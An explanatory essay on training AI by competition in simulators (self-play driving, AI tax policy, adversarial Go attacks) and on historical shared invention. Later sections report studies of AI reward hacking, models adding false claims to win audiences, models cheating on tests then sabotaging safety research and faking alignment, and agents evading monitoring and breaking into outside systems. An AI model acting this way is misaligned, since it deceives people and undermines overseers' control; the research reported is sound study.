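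The weights on most of these terms vary at random from one road user to the next, and the network receives the weights of the one it is controlling. So a single network can produce cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights, and a few who drive against the traffic. Since no driver can observe another's weights, each has to be ready for all of these. The researchers also made up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These erratic drivers are there only for the others to deal with, and the program doesn't learn from their experience.

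Most driving is uneventful, and the program throws away the 80% or so of its experience in which things went roughly as well as it had predicted. Difficult skills took an enormous amount of practice. In one test, an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway and the cars have to merge. The cars left their lanes and crashed after 100 million steps of training (a step is one decision by one road user), but all of them got through reliably after 100 billion.

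Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three established driving benchmarks. It beat the best earlier policy on each, even though engineers had trained or designed those earlier policies for that benchmark. One of the three, Waymax, starts from scenes that Waymo's cars recorded on real streets. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. The benchmark caused most of the others, either by steering another car into the policy's car or by starting the scene with a collision already under way.

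In the best-known result, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or over 3 million km at about 20 km/h. For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. But the 17.5-year result comes from Gigaflow itself, where the same policy controlled all the traffic. For this test, the researchers also set every driver to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances. The result shows that the policy drives extremely safely among careful copies of itself. The benchmarks are better evidence of how it would handle other drivers.

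### Rivals who both want to avoid a crash

Most of the famous successes of self-play are in zero-sum games or similar ones. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that driving probably isn't a zero-sum game.

Suppose two drivers reach a gap wide enough for only one car. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both wait, they get 0, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each. The drivers compete over who goes first, but the game isn't zero-sum, because their combined payoff can be 4, 0 or −20 depending on what they do. When only one driver waits, even that driver gets more than if both had waited or both had gone.

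Each driver in Gigaflow has its own reward and gains nothing from another's failure. The drivers compete only because they need the same stretch of road. In scenes from Waymo's recordings, Cornelisse and colleagues used an even simpler reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. After a day's training on one GPU, their drivers reached the destination 99.8% of the time in 10,000 new scenes, with a collision rate of about 0.4%. So selfish drivers can learn to avoid one another if both are penalized for a crash.

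Both drivers have to try to avoid collisions, though. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system in which each vehicle's weight on collisions varied evenly between 0 and 1. Pairs in which at least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1 should make up about 19% of all pairs (1 − 0.9²), but they accounted for 49% of collisions. The other driver's weight made little difference, which suggests that one reckless driver could cause crashes that a careful one couldn't prevent.

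Gigaflow is therefore strong evidence that real stakes are unnecessary, but mixed evidence for the value of rivalry, because the simulated drivers were learning to share the road as much as to compete for it.

Like the simulated sumo wrestlers, drivers that train only with copies of themselves may come to depend on one another's habits. In *TerraZero*, a simulator from Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) added road users that follow fixed rules, along with parked cars, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Their policy scored 94.2 out of 100 on nuPlan, another of the three benchmarks, while Gigaflow's scored 93.8. The gap is small, but a learner can evidently get some of the interaction it needs from road users that never learn or compete for reward.

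### From rectangles to camera images

A real car has to work from camera images and other sensor readings, not a list of rectangles. In 2026 two groups found ways to change a policy's inputs while keeping what it had learned in self-play.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a "teacher" by self-play on positions and speeds, much as in Gigaflow. They then trained a larger "student" network on simple computer-drawn views, in which cars are boxes and lanes are strips. The student drove all the vehicles and learned to match the teacher's choices in each situation. Finally, the researchers paired real camera images with drawn views of the same scenes. They retrained only the part of the student that processes images, until it gave the planning part nearly the same information from a photograph as from a drawing.

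They tested the student in HUGSIM, which rebuilds recorded street scenes in photorealistic 3D so that a policy can drive through them. The student averaged 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. The gap was much wider with a simpler network that plans only one path at a time, which averaged 33.2 as the student and 20.7 when trained to imitate human drivers.

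Rowe and colleagues also measured how much the other learners contributed. The simpler student scored 33.2 when it drove every car in the scene, 30.1 when it drove only one, and 18.6 when it only copied examples and never drove during training. So most of the improvement over copying came from letting the student make its own mistakes and see the right answer. Sharing the road with other learners added about 3 points, and part of that may come from having more training data, since every car in a shared scene supplies some.

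At Applied Intuition, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, used 2.4 billion km of self-play and then 1.83 million pairs of images and scene descriptions. Their camera-based policy scored 0.490 on a set of HUGSIM scenes, close to the 0.520 of the self-play policy it learned from and above the best published rival's 0.452. (They changed how two parts of the score work, so their results aren't comparable with those of Rowe and colleagues.)

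Both camera policies did worse than one trained to imitate human drivers in HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars may try to hit the policy's car. Rowe and colleagues found that their policy tended to give way and get stuck, while the imitation-trained policy drove fast enough to escape. Their policy hit things at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitation-trained policy, so its lower score may partly reflect safer driving.

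These results come from benchmarks, and even a photorealistic street is a simulation. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), another project on moving driving policies out of simulators, describes real-world deployment as still limited. One reason is that most policies rely on information only the simulator can supply.

Sisask and colleagues hope to use a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, and trained two policies on a detailed map of the city. On one standard set of test routes, both scored about 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow's scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, so the comparison doesn't show that the method fails. But Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies still collide and leave the road too often for real use. They also assumed that the policies had perfect knowledge of every nearby object, which no real sensor provides.

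### Simulated taxpayers

A government has even less freedom to experiment than a carmaker. It can't try thousands of tax schedules on its citizens and keep the best. The AI Economist, the tax simulation described earlier, moved this search into a computer. Its planner has to find taxes that work well once the self-interested workers have adapted to them. If τ is the tax schedule, b(τ) is the workers' best response to it, and W is social welfare, the planner's problem is:

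choose τ to maximise W(τ, b(τ))

An example with one worker shows why b(τ) matters. Suppose she earns 1 per unit of labour L, pays a share t of her earnings in tax, and finds work increasingly tiring, so that her utility is (1 − t)L − L²/2. Her utility is highest when L = 1 − t. With no tax she supplies 1 unit, and a planner who expected her to keep doing so would predict that an 80% tax raises 0.8. But she would cut her labour to 0.2, so the tax would raise only 0.16. A 50% tax would raise the most revenue, 0.25.

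With several workers who trade with one another, nobody can write down b(τ), so the program has to learn it. On the inner level of training, the workers learn what to do under the current taxes. On the outer level, the planner learns which taxes lead to the highest welfare. This is difficult because the workers and the planner keep changing each other's problem. A worker who has just adapted to one schedule meets a new one, and the planner may reject a good schedule because the workers haven't adjusted to it yet.

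Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by staggering the learning. At first the workers face no penalty for working, and the program introduces the penalty gradually so that they don't give up before discovering how to earn. Then it introduces taxes, which are highly random at first, so the workers learn to respond to almost any schedule. The planner starts looking for a good schedule only after that. It can try taxes that would wreck a real economy, because they affect no real households.

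Unlike an ordinary income tax, the schedule it found in the four-worker world had its highest rates on incomes in the middle, between 39 and 160 coins, and lower rates on either side. The workers also behaved in ways that nobody had programmed. High earners learned to bunch their income into some years and earn little in others, which put more of it into low-rate brackets. A higher tax on large incomes also hurt the poorest workers, who never earned enough to pay it, because the best builder bought less wood and stone from them. The Saez formula misses this effect because it assumes that one worker's response doesn't affect another's income.

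With ten workers instead of four, the advantage over the Saez schedule shrank from 8% to 2% on one measure of welfare, and from 12% to 8.6% on the other, equality multiplied by productivity. The measure also affected how the older tax systems ranked. The Saez schedule always beat a simplified American one on the first measure but often lost to it on the second. Simulation cannot settle which measure a country should use.

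Zheng and colleagues say that their method escapes the Lucas critique, a standard objection in economics that past data can't predict the effects of a new policy because people will change their behaviour in response to it. Their simulated workers do change their behaviour, but only in ways that the simulation allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on people not responding in ways outside the modelled actions. Real taxpayers can emigrate, hide income or vote the government out. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the AI Economist, states that its researchers do not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

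A more recent successor, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), tries to make the workers more like people. A language model plays up to 100 characters, with earning power drawn from American census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works over 60 hours a week and sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Each character chooses its weekly hours, and another copy of the model acts as the planner and adjusts seven tax brackets. The model's parameters never change, so it learns only from a record of earlier choices and results that the program adds to its instructions.

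The planner again had to give the workers time to respond. Welfare reached 90% of the best achievable level when it waited 128 steps between tax changes, but only 62% when it waited 8. Karten and colleagues report higher welfare than under the Saez schedule in their summary but similar welfare in their introduction, so any advantage is probably modest. In one version, the workers read platforms from the planner and a challenger each year, then vote on whether to replace the planner. This puts political competition inside the simulation too, with a losing candidate that is text rather than a person.

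Census data can make the incomes in a simulation realistic, but the simulated people may still behave unrealistically. A language model may convincingly explain why an entrepreneur resents taxes and still be wrong about how many fewer hours she would work if they rose.

### When the losses stay inside

The driving and tax examples suggest four conditions for confinement to work.

The simulator must be accurate in whatever affects which policy is best. Gigaflow could leave out the colour of cars, and even images, because they don't affect when to brake. Small differences in steering, however, mattered a great deal. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no real progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, until the researchers varied how strongly each training vehicle responded to the controls. Varying whatever is uncertain helps, but only with things the designers have thought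 of. The simulator behind *TerraTransfer* has no brake lights or hand signals, so its drivers can't learn to use them. Some real trials are still necessary to find such gaps. Training in simulation first makes these trials fewer and safer, because people test a trained policy instead of a beginner.

The goal must also be measurable, as it was for AlphaEvolve. A program can count collisions easily, but Sisask and colleagues couldn't find a general rule for deciding whether a car had given way at a stop line.

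To keep losses inside a simulation, the competitors must be unable to affect anything outside it. A driver in Gigaflow can only change its simulated acceleration, and a worker in *LLM Economist* can only choose how many hours to work. But an agent that practises negotiation by sending real emails affects real people when it fails, and so does a trading program that learns with real money.

Finally, the losses stay inside the simulation only if the deployed policy does not compete with real people. A policy for controlling a chemical reactor takes nothing from anyone. A pricing policy that learned by beating simulated shops will compete with real ones, and their owners will bear the losses. Driving falls in between, since a car that pushes into a gap takes it from a person, but the designers can choose a cautious setting before deploying it. A new tax schedule also creates winners and losers,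 but their gains and losses come from the policy itself and would be the same if an economist had worked it out on paper.

Keeping competition inside a simulation doesn't remove all the rivalry outside it. Apple and Applied Intuition may pay for simulators partly because they hope to beat their competitors. Academic groups such as the one in Tartu do similar work without selling cars, which suggests that commercial rivalry isn't the only possible motive.

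Hayek's argument applies most strongly to the condition that the simulation be faithful, because he held that people discover some facts only by competing. Simulated workers can surprise their designers, as the tax-dodgers did, but their discoveries follow from rules and preferences that somebody has already supplied. A simulated market could find the best price for a kit footbridge only if its designers already knew what farmers would pay.

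## What competitive training carries out of the simulation

Even when the losses of competition stay inside a simulator, people then use the winning policy in the real world, with whatever behaviors helped it win. Some of these may have worked only because of the agents it trained with or the way the simulator scored it, and they can cause trouble once the policy shares a road or a market with people.

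Rivalry isn't always to blame. Any program that trains on a flawed score can learn the wrong thing, with or without an opponent.

### Driving habits that people don't share

Drivers all have to keep to the same side of the road, but it doesn't matter which. A policy that trains only with copies of itself could settle on either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call such conventions "alien" and warn that a policy whose only goal is to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

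The self-play drivers intended for Tartu had a milder form of this problem. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, where a line marks the place for the side-road car to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers hid the line from both drivers, the outcome changed in only one meeting. This behaviour works between two copies of the same policy, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

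Designers can discourage odd habits by adding terms to the reward, but Gigaflow needed nine of them, each tuned separately. Cornelisse and colleagues kept the reward simple, at 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. They then added a small amount of human driving. First they trained a network, the "anchor", to imitate 30 minutes of recordings. Then they froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for differing from it:

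penalty = λ × average of D, where D = Σ h(a) × ln(h(a) ÷ π(a))

Here h(a) is the probability that the anchor takes action a in a given situation, π(a) is the probability that the new policy takes it, and λ is the weight on the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the anchor brakes at some junction with probability 0.8 and drives on with probability 0.2.

| Policy's chance of braking | Policy's chance of driving on | D |
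|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.36 |

The penalty is small when the policy differs modestly from human behavior and large when it rarely does what people usually do. The policy can still depart from human habits if the extra reward outweighs the penalty, so it can become a better driver than the anchor.

The researchers tested their policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed paths recorded from real traffic. For comparison, they included a leading model trained mainly by imitation.

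| Training | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data helped little. But the policy also left the road more often. Assuming no scene included both an at-fault collision and a road departure, the share of scenes with either fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The remaining collisions were much less severe. With self-play alone, 23.3% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for a policy trained with human data.

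Much of the difference from human driving was haste. Drivers trained by self-play alone finished a scene in 38 time steps on average, while those trained with human data took 64. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, so a policy does better by hurrying even when nobody is racing it.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a model already trained on a large dataset of human driving. The policy earned extra reward for actions to which this model assigned a high probability. It scored 0.741 on a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone. The best imitation model scored 0.766 but simulated only about a tenth as many scenes per second.

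Recorded road users can't react to the policy's car, so these tests show only part of what would happen among people. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes they could find. They leave open whether the improvement would carry over to real roads.

### A way round the red light

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that leads into a junction. A car loses reward if it touches the line while the light is red. But the line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, and one of the two policies learned to run red lights without a penalty by using that lane to drive round the line. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend.

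Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of this policy's red-light violations in the CARLA simulator. About 16% involved the oncoming lane. The other 84% probably came from a difference between the two simulators' rules. In training, a car that crossed the line before the light changed committed no violation, but CARLA penalised it if it wasn't yet fully inside the junction.

Both policies scored far below Gigaflow's on all three sets of CARLA routes, but the gap was much smaller on Waymax. All scores are out of 100.

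| Benchmark | Tartu, simpler network | Tartu, transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The trick with the oncoming lane explains little of this gap. The Tartu cars also took wrong turns, got stuck and ignored stop signs, which their reward didn't penalise. Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran red lights, which is puzzling because Sisask and colleagues believe its designers modelled the lights in much the same way. Evidently, a policy won't always exploit a loophole in its score.

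They suggest adding a penalty for running a red light at a junction, but they haven't tested it. It would close only this loophole.

The box-surfing seekers in hide-and-seek also exploited a flaw in their simulator, but they did it to beat a rival. A driver alone on the map would save just as much time by using the Tartu loophole and going round the line.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

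Go programs that learn by self-play are much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to defeat a frozen copy of one of the best, KataGo. It won more than 97% of games. The adversary didn't play Go well, but won by leading KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

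The attack relies on a group of stones that forms a ring. KataGo misjudges how safe such a group is and loses all of it. The danger is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

The first defense was to train KataGo against the attack. Its developer started some self-play games from positions like those in the attack, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary a little more, it won up to 92% of games with a slight variation on the ring. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer then added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move.

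The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could win again or ran out of computing time. The final KataGo usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new adversary from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The new adversary won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, well above what KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. It did worse when KataGo examined more positions.

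The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design had trouble recognising rings. The new program also lost to ring attacks.

Since a new network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play. If both players wrongly believe that a ring is safe, neither attacks it, so their games contain no examples of a captured ring that could correct the belief.

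More varied opponents helped, as they did for AlphaStar and the simulated sumo wrestlers, but not enough. A person sees most of the later attacks as the same trick with a ring of a different size or shape, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch. The newest version tested was from May 2024, so these tests can't show whether later versions have the same weakness.

KataGo won its ordinary games, so they didn't reveal its blind spot. A long safety record among copies of the same policy, like Gigaflow's, can't rule out a similar blind spot.

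### Learning to please an audience

A policy trained to win people over might learn to mislead them. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales version, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to write more like the other one. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each customer thought of the pitches.

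El and Zou did the same with campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles. After training on 1,024 examples of each kind, the models wrote about another 1,024. GPT-4o then checked the results for false claims and other harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, with the gain measured in head-to-head contests against the untrained model:

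| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also became more populist, with more talk of enemies threatening the country.

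Training increased Llama's sales to simulated customers, and real people also preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures appear to come from two different training methods. Without text feedback, Llama gained 6.3 points and its deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and its deceptive pitches rose by 14.0%. The election figures in the summary combine results from two different models.

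A 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. Even if each had turned a loss into a win, they would have added only 0.3 points to the win rate. Nearly all of the 5.9-point gain must have come from something other than the false claims that GPT-4o detected, so a seller could probably screen out those claims and lose few sales.

The evidence is stronger for social media, where Qwen's false claims almost tripled. But Llama's fell by 29% on the same task while its posts became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the study with customers, voters and readers described by age, income and education instead of life stories. The models generally gained at least as much as before. Populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose, but false claims in the election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

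El and Zou suggest checking for harmful content during training, or using real readers, who might know when a claim is false, but they didn't test any remedy. They ran into one existing safeguard when OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused to train a model on their election material. They found no comparable limits on training for sales or social media.

### Cheating that spreads

El and Zou's models misbehaved at the task they had trained on. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that misbehaviour can also spread to unrelated tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how language models in that study learned to cheat on programming exercises and then began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to go along with their training. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that cheating on these exercises was acceptable,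 a method called inoculation prompting.

One possible explanation is that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with bad character in general. If it cheats when it has been told not to, training may also strengthen the other traits it associates with bad character. This effect would be weaker when the model has permission to cheat, because permitted cheating is less of a sign of bad character.

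Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then placed the models in invented situations, such as a trading firm where an AI system could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt behaved worse than models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated just as much on the problems, but otherwise behaved about as well as those that had never learned to.

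They also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model's answers came to favor cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model can therefore express the view its trainers intended and still behave badly after later training.

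Inoculation prompting isn't a reliable fix either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic has reported that the effect sometimes weakens during training and that it is hard to predict which prompts will work. Repairing the tests is a more direct solution. When Jose and Stastny removed the loopholes, the models couldn't learn to cheat and behaved better elsewhere, but someone has to find the loopholes first.

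*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a much larger model trained on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. The misbehaviour was severe, but narrower than the 2025 study might have suggested. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation worked together to break into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

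### What rivalry adds

The programming exercises had no opponent. The models learned to cheat because the tests rewarded cheating, and any program that learned from those tests would do the same.

The alien driving habits come from self-play, but not from competition. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the same thing happens in Hanabi, a card game in which all the players are on one team. Agents that have practised only with copies of themselves develop private conventions that confuse human partners. The problem is a lack of variety in training partners, and a shared reward doesn't solve it.

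KataGo's blind spots probably have a similar origin. Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to fool them. Most of those systems never trained against an opponent. Competition also exposed KataGo's blind spots, since it took a new kind of rival to find what self-play had missed.

*Moloch's Bargain* is harder to classify. El and Zou present it as a study of competition, but one model wrote both pitches, and the program just deleted the losing text. This is closer to the engineer comparing her ten bridge models than to ten firms bidding for work. El and Zou didn't test it, but if the customers had rated each pitch separately and the program had kept those with high ratings, training would have rewarded exaggeration in much the same way.

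*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing selection without rivalry. In the experiment, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with slightly different written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units of money. One market charged agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged nothing for wrong answers but 1 for each token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote. The program replaced any agent that went bankrupt with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable. The agents never learned the rules or their results.

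In the first market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working saved money but made more mistakes. Accuracy didn't fall in a control group where the program removed agents at random, so altering the instructions didn't cause the collapse. Pilgrim and colleagues describe this as competition, but no agent could take money from another. Agents went bankrupt only through their own costs, so selection on a score that left out accuracy was enough to cause the collapse in accuracy.

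Language models may also deceive without being trained to. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid against each other for contracts by describing what they could do. Before they had any chance to adapt, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, each made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. Their win rates rose after they revised their strategies, and Qwen, which had permission to deceive, also told more lies. But every version of the task had a rival bidder, so the study can't show how often the same models would have lied if theirs had been the only bid.

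Rivalry can still make people lose more by being honest. Suppose an honest pitch wins over 50 customers in 100 and an exaggerated one 56. A seller on commission has a reason to exaggerate even without rivals, but one who earns a fixed bonus for reaching 45 customers can get it honestly. If a rival begins to exaggerate and takes ten of her customers, though, she will miss her target unless she exaggerates too.

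*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gives some evidence of this from simulated online sellers. The sellers faced financial pressure from higher platform fees, debt or a price war with other sellers. When buyers had only the sellers' reputations to go on, dishonest sales made up a similar share of profits in all three cases, between 3.0% and 4.1% on average. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, almost eliminated deception under the higher fees and the debt, but in the price war deception remained about as common as with reputations alone.

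## Sharing discoveries instead of competing for them

Firms usually guard their technical knowledge, since a rival that learned to make the same product more cheaply could undercut them. But some firms have told their competitors exactly what they built and how well it worked, and their industries improved quickly.

### Taller furnaces

In *Collective invention*, Allen (1983) studied how blast furnaces, which turn ore into iron, improved in Cleveland, a district in north-east England. When a firm's new furnace design proved cheaper to run, the firm shared the details with its competitors. Engineers presented the designs at meetings and published them in journals, and nobody patented them. The next firm to build a furnace took the successful change a little further. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, dates the episode to 1850–1875 and adds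 that the firms spent little on looking for new knowledge, since they learned from furnaces they were building anyway.

A visiting ironmaster from Staffordshire described the results in a letter published in 1869 in Scientific American's *English Improvements in Smelting Iron Ores*. Six years earlier, he wrote, furnaces in the Cleveland area had looked much like those in Staffordshire and burned 30 to 36 hundredweight of coke per ton of iron (there are 20 hundredweight in a ton). Now they stood 75 to 105 feet high and burned from 28 hundredweight down to 16 or less, so the best used about half as much coke as the most efficient furnaces had before.

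The furnaces had become wider as well as taller, and their air hotter, so the visitor couldn't easily tell which change had saved the fuel. He found a clue in Shropshire, where a Mr Horton had raised four furnaces by 20 feet without widening them or heating the air, and saved 7 hundredweight of coke per ton. The letter is an example of sharing, since it urged one iron district to copy another.

Nuvolari's *Open source software development* (2005) gives Allen's three reasons why the ironmasters were willing to share. Nobody had a good theory of how furnaces worked, so each new one was an experiment that everyone could learn from. Independent engineers designed the furnaces, and published successes brought them more work. Many ironmasters also owned local ore mines or the rights to them. Ore became more valuable when the district's furnaces improved on average, so a mine owner gained from a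 neighbour's better furnace.

That last reason means the reward was partly shared. Both groups had stopped competing over knowledge, but the engineers still competed for commissions and the ironmasters still sold iron in the same market.

### A monthly report on steam engines

Cornwall's copper and tin mines used steam engines to pump out water, and the coal had to be shipped from Wales at high cost. Engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. John Smeaton improved the early engines by building a small model and varying one part at a time, much like the engineer with her model bridges. In 1772 he produced an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double that of earlier engines.

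James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, and it could eventually raise 26 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a third of the money they saved on fuel. They refused to license the design to engineers who wanted to improve it, including Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a two-cylinder engine in 1781. The patent's expiry in 1800 wasn't enough to restart innovation. Progress was slow for the next decade because the mine owners were content to be free of the royalties.

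In 1811, a group of Cornish mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design and performance of each steam engine. Efficiency then rose steadily. The engineers also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of British steam-engine patents up to 1812 but only 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, the period in which the Cornish engine was developed. John Taylor, a mine owner, wrote in 1830 that since Boulton and Watt's time "no one who has improved our engines has reaped pecuniary reward", and that these engineers should at least have the credit.

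The reports probably explain only part of the improvement. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf began building high-pressure engines in Cornwall, and a mining boom gave engineers many new engines to try ideas on. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, although the reports continued until 1904.

The managers wanted to spread the best methods and also to make engineers compete. A table that showed everyone how to build a good engine also showed whose engines were bad. As Nuvolari puts it, the mine owners collaborated while the engineers competed. The case is good evidence that inventors don't need exclusive rights, but because the engineers still had rivals, it doesn't show that inventors can do without competition.

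The preference for openness also kept a good engine from spreading. In 1841 James Sims patented an engine that soon had the second-best performance in the reports, but other engineers and mine owners mostly refused to adopt it because it was patented.

Nuvolari sees a modern parallel in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Linus Torvalds announced the Linux operating system in 1991 and invited others to help. The project lists contributors in a credit file, and its leaders decide which changes go into the next release. For a time, odd-numbered releases included experimental features and even-numbered releases included only features that had proved stable, so users could choose between exploring and exploiting. Contributors whose changes are rejected lose some time and perhaps some pride. Companies such as Red Hat, which sold support for Linux, benefited from outsiders'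 improvements much as the owners of ore mines had.

### Why sharing doesn't always ruin the firms that share

*Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2019) explains why an invention may stay profitable even when rivals can copy it, while an old technology is still in use. Economists usually assume that the profits disappear once rivals can copy the invention.

Suppose a yard of cloth costs 10 to weave by hand and 4 on a power loom, but there aren't enough power looms to supply everyone. Customers still need the handloom weavers, so the price stays near 10. If a mill finds a way to weave for 3, it earns about 7 a yard whether or not it tells a neighbouring mill how. If it shares the method, the neighbour may return the favour. But once power looms can supply the whole market, competition pushes the price down to 4. The mill then earns 1 a yard if it keeps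 its method secret, and loses that profit if it shares.

American weaving followed this pattern. In about 1817, William Gilmour let another mechanic have the drawings of his power loom for $10, and cotton manufacturers later raised $1,500 to thank him. By 1835, the labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth had fallen from 39.6 minutes on a handloom to 8.3. A patented device accounted for only about 3 of the 31 minutes saved.

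Patents earned little in these years. The Boston Manufacturing Company took in $8,354 from licences between 1817 and 1823, while it paid its shareholders $718,000, mostly out of profits from making cloth. It gave up licensing to outsiders and used its workshop to build looms for itself and closely related firms. A shortage of people who could build and run the machines held back its competitors. Gilmour himself couldn't get his loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how.

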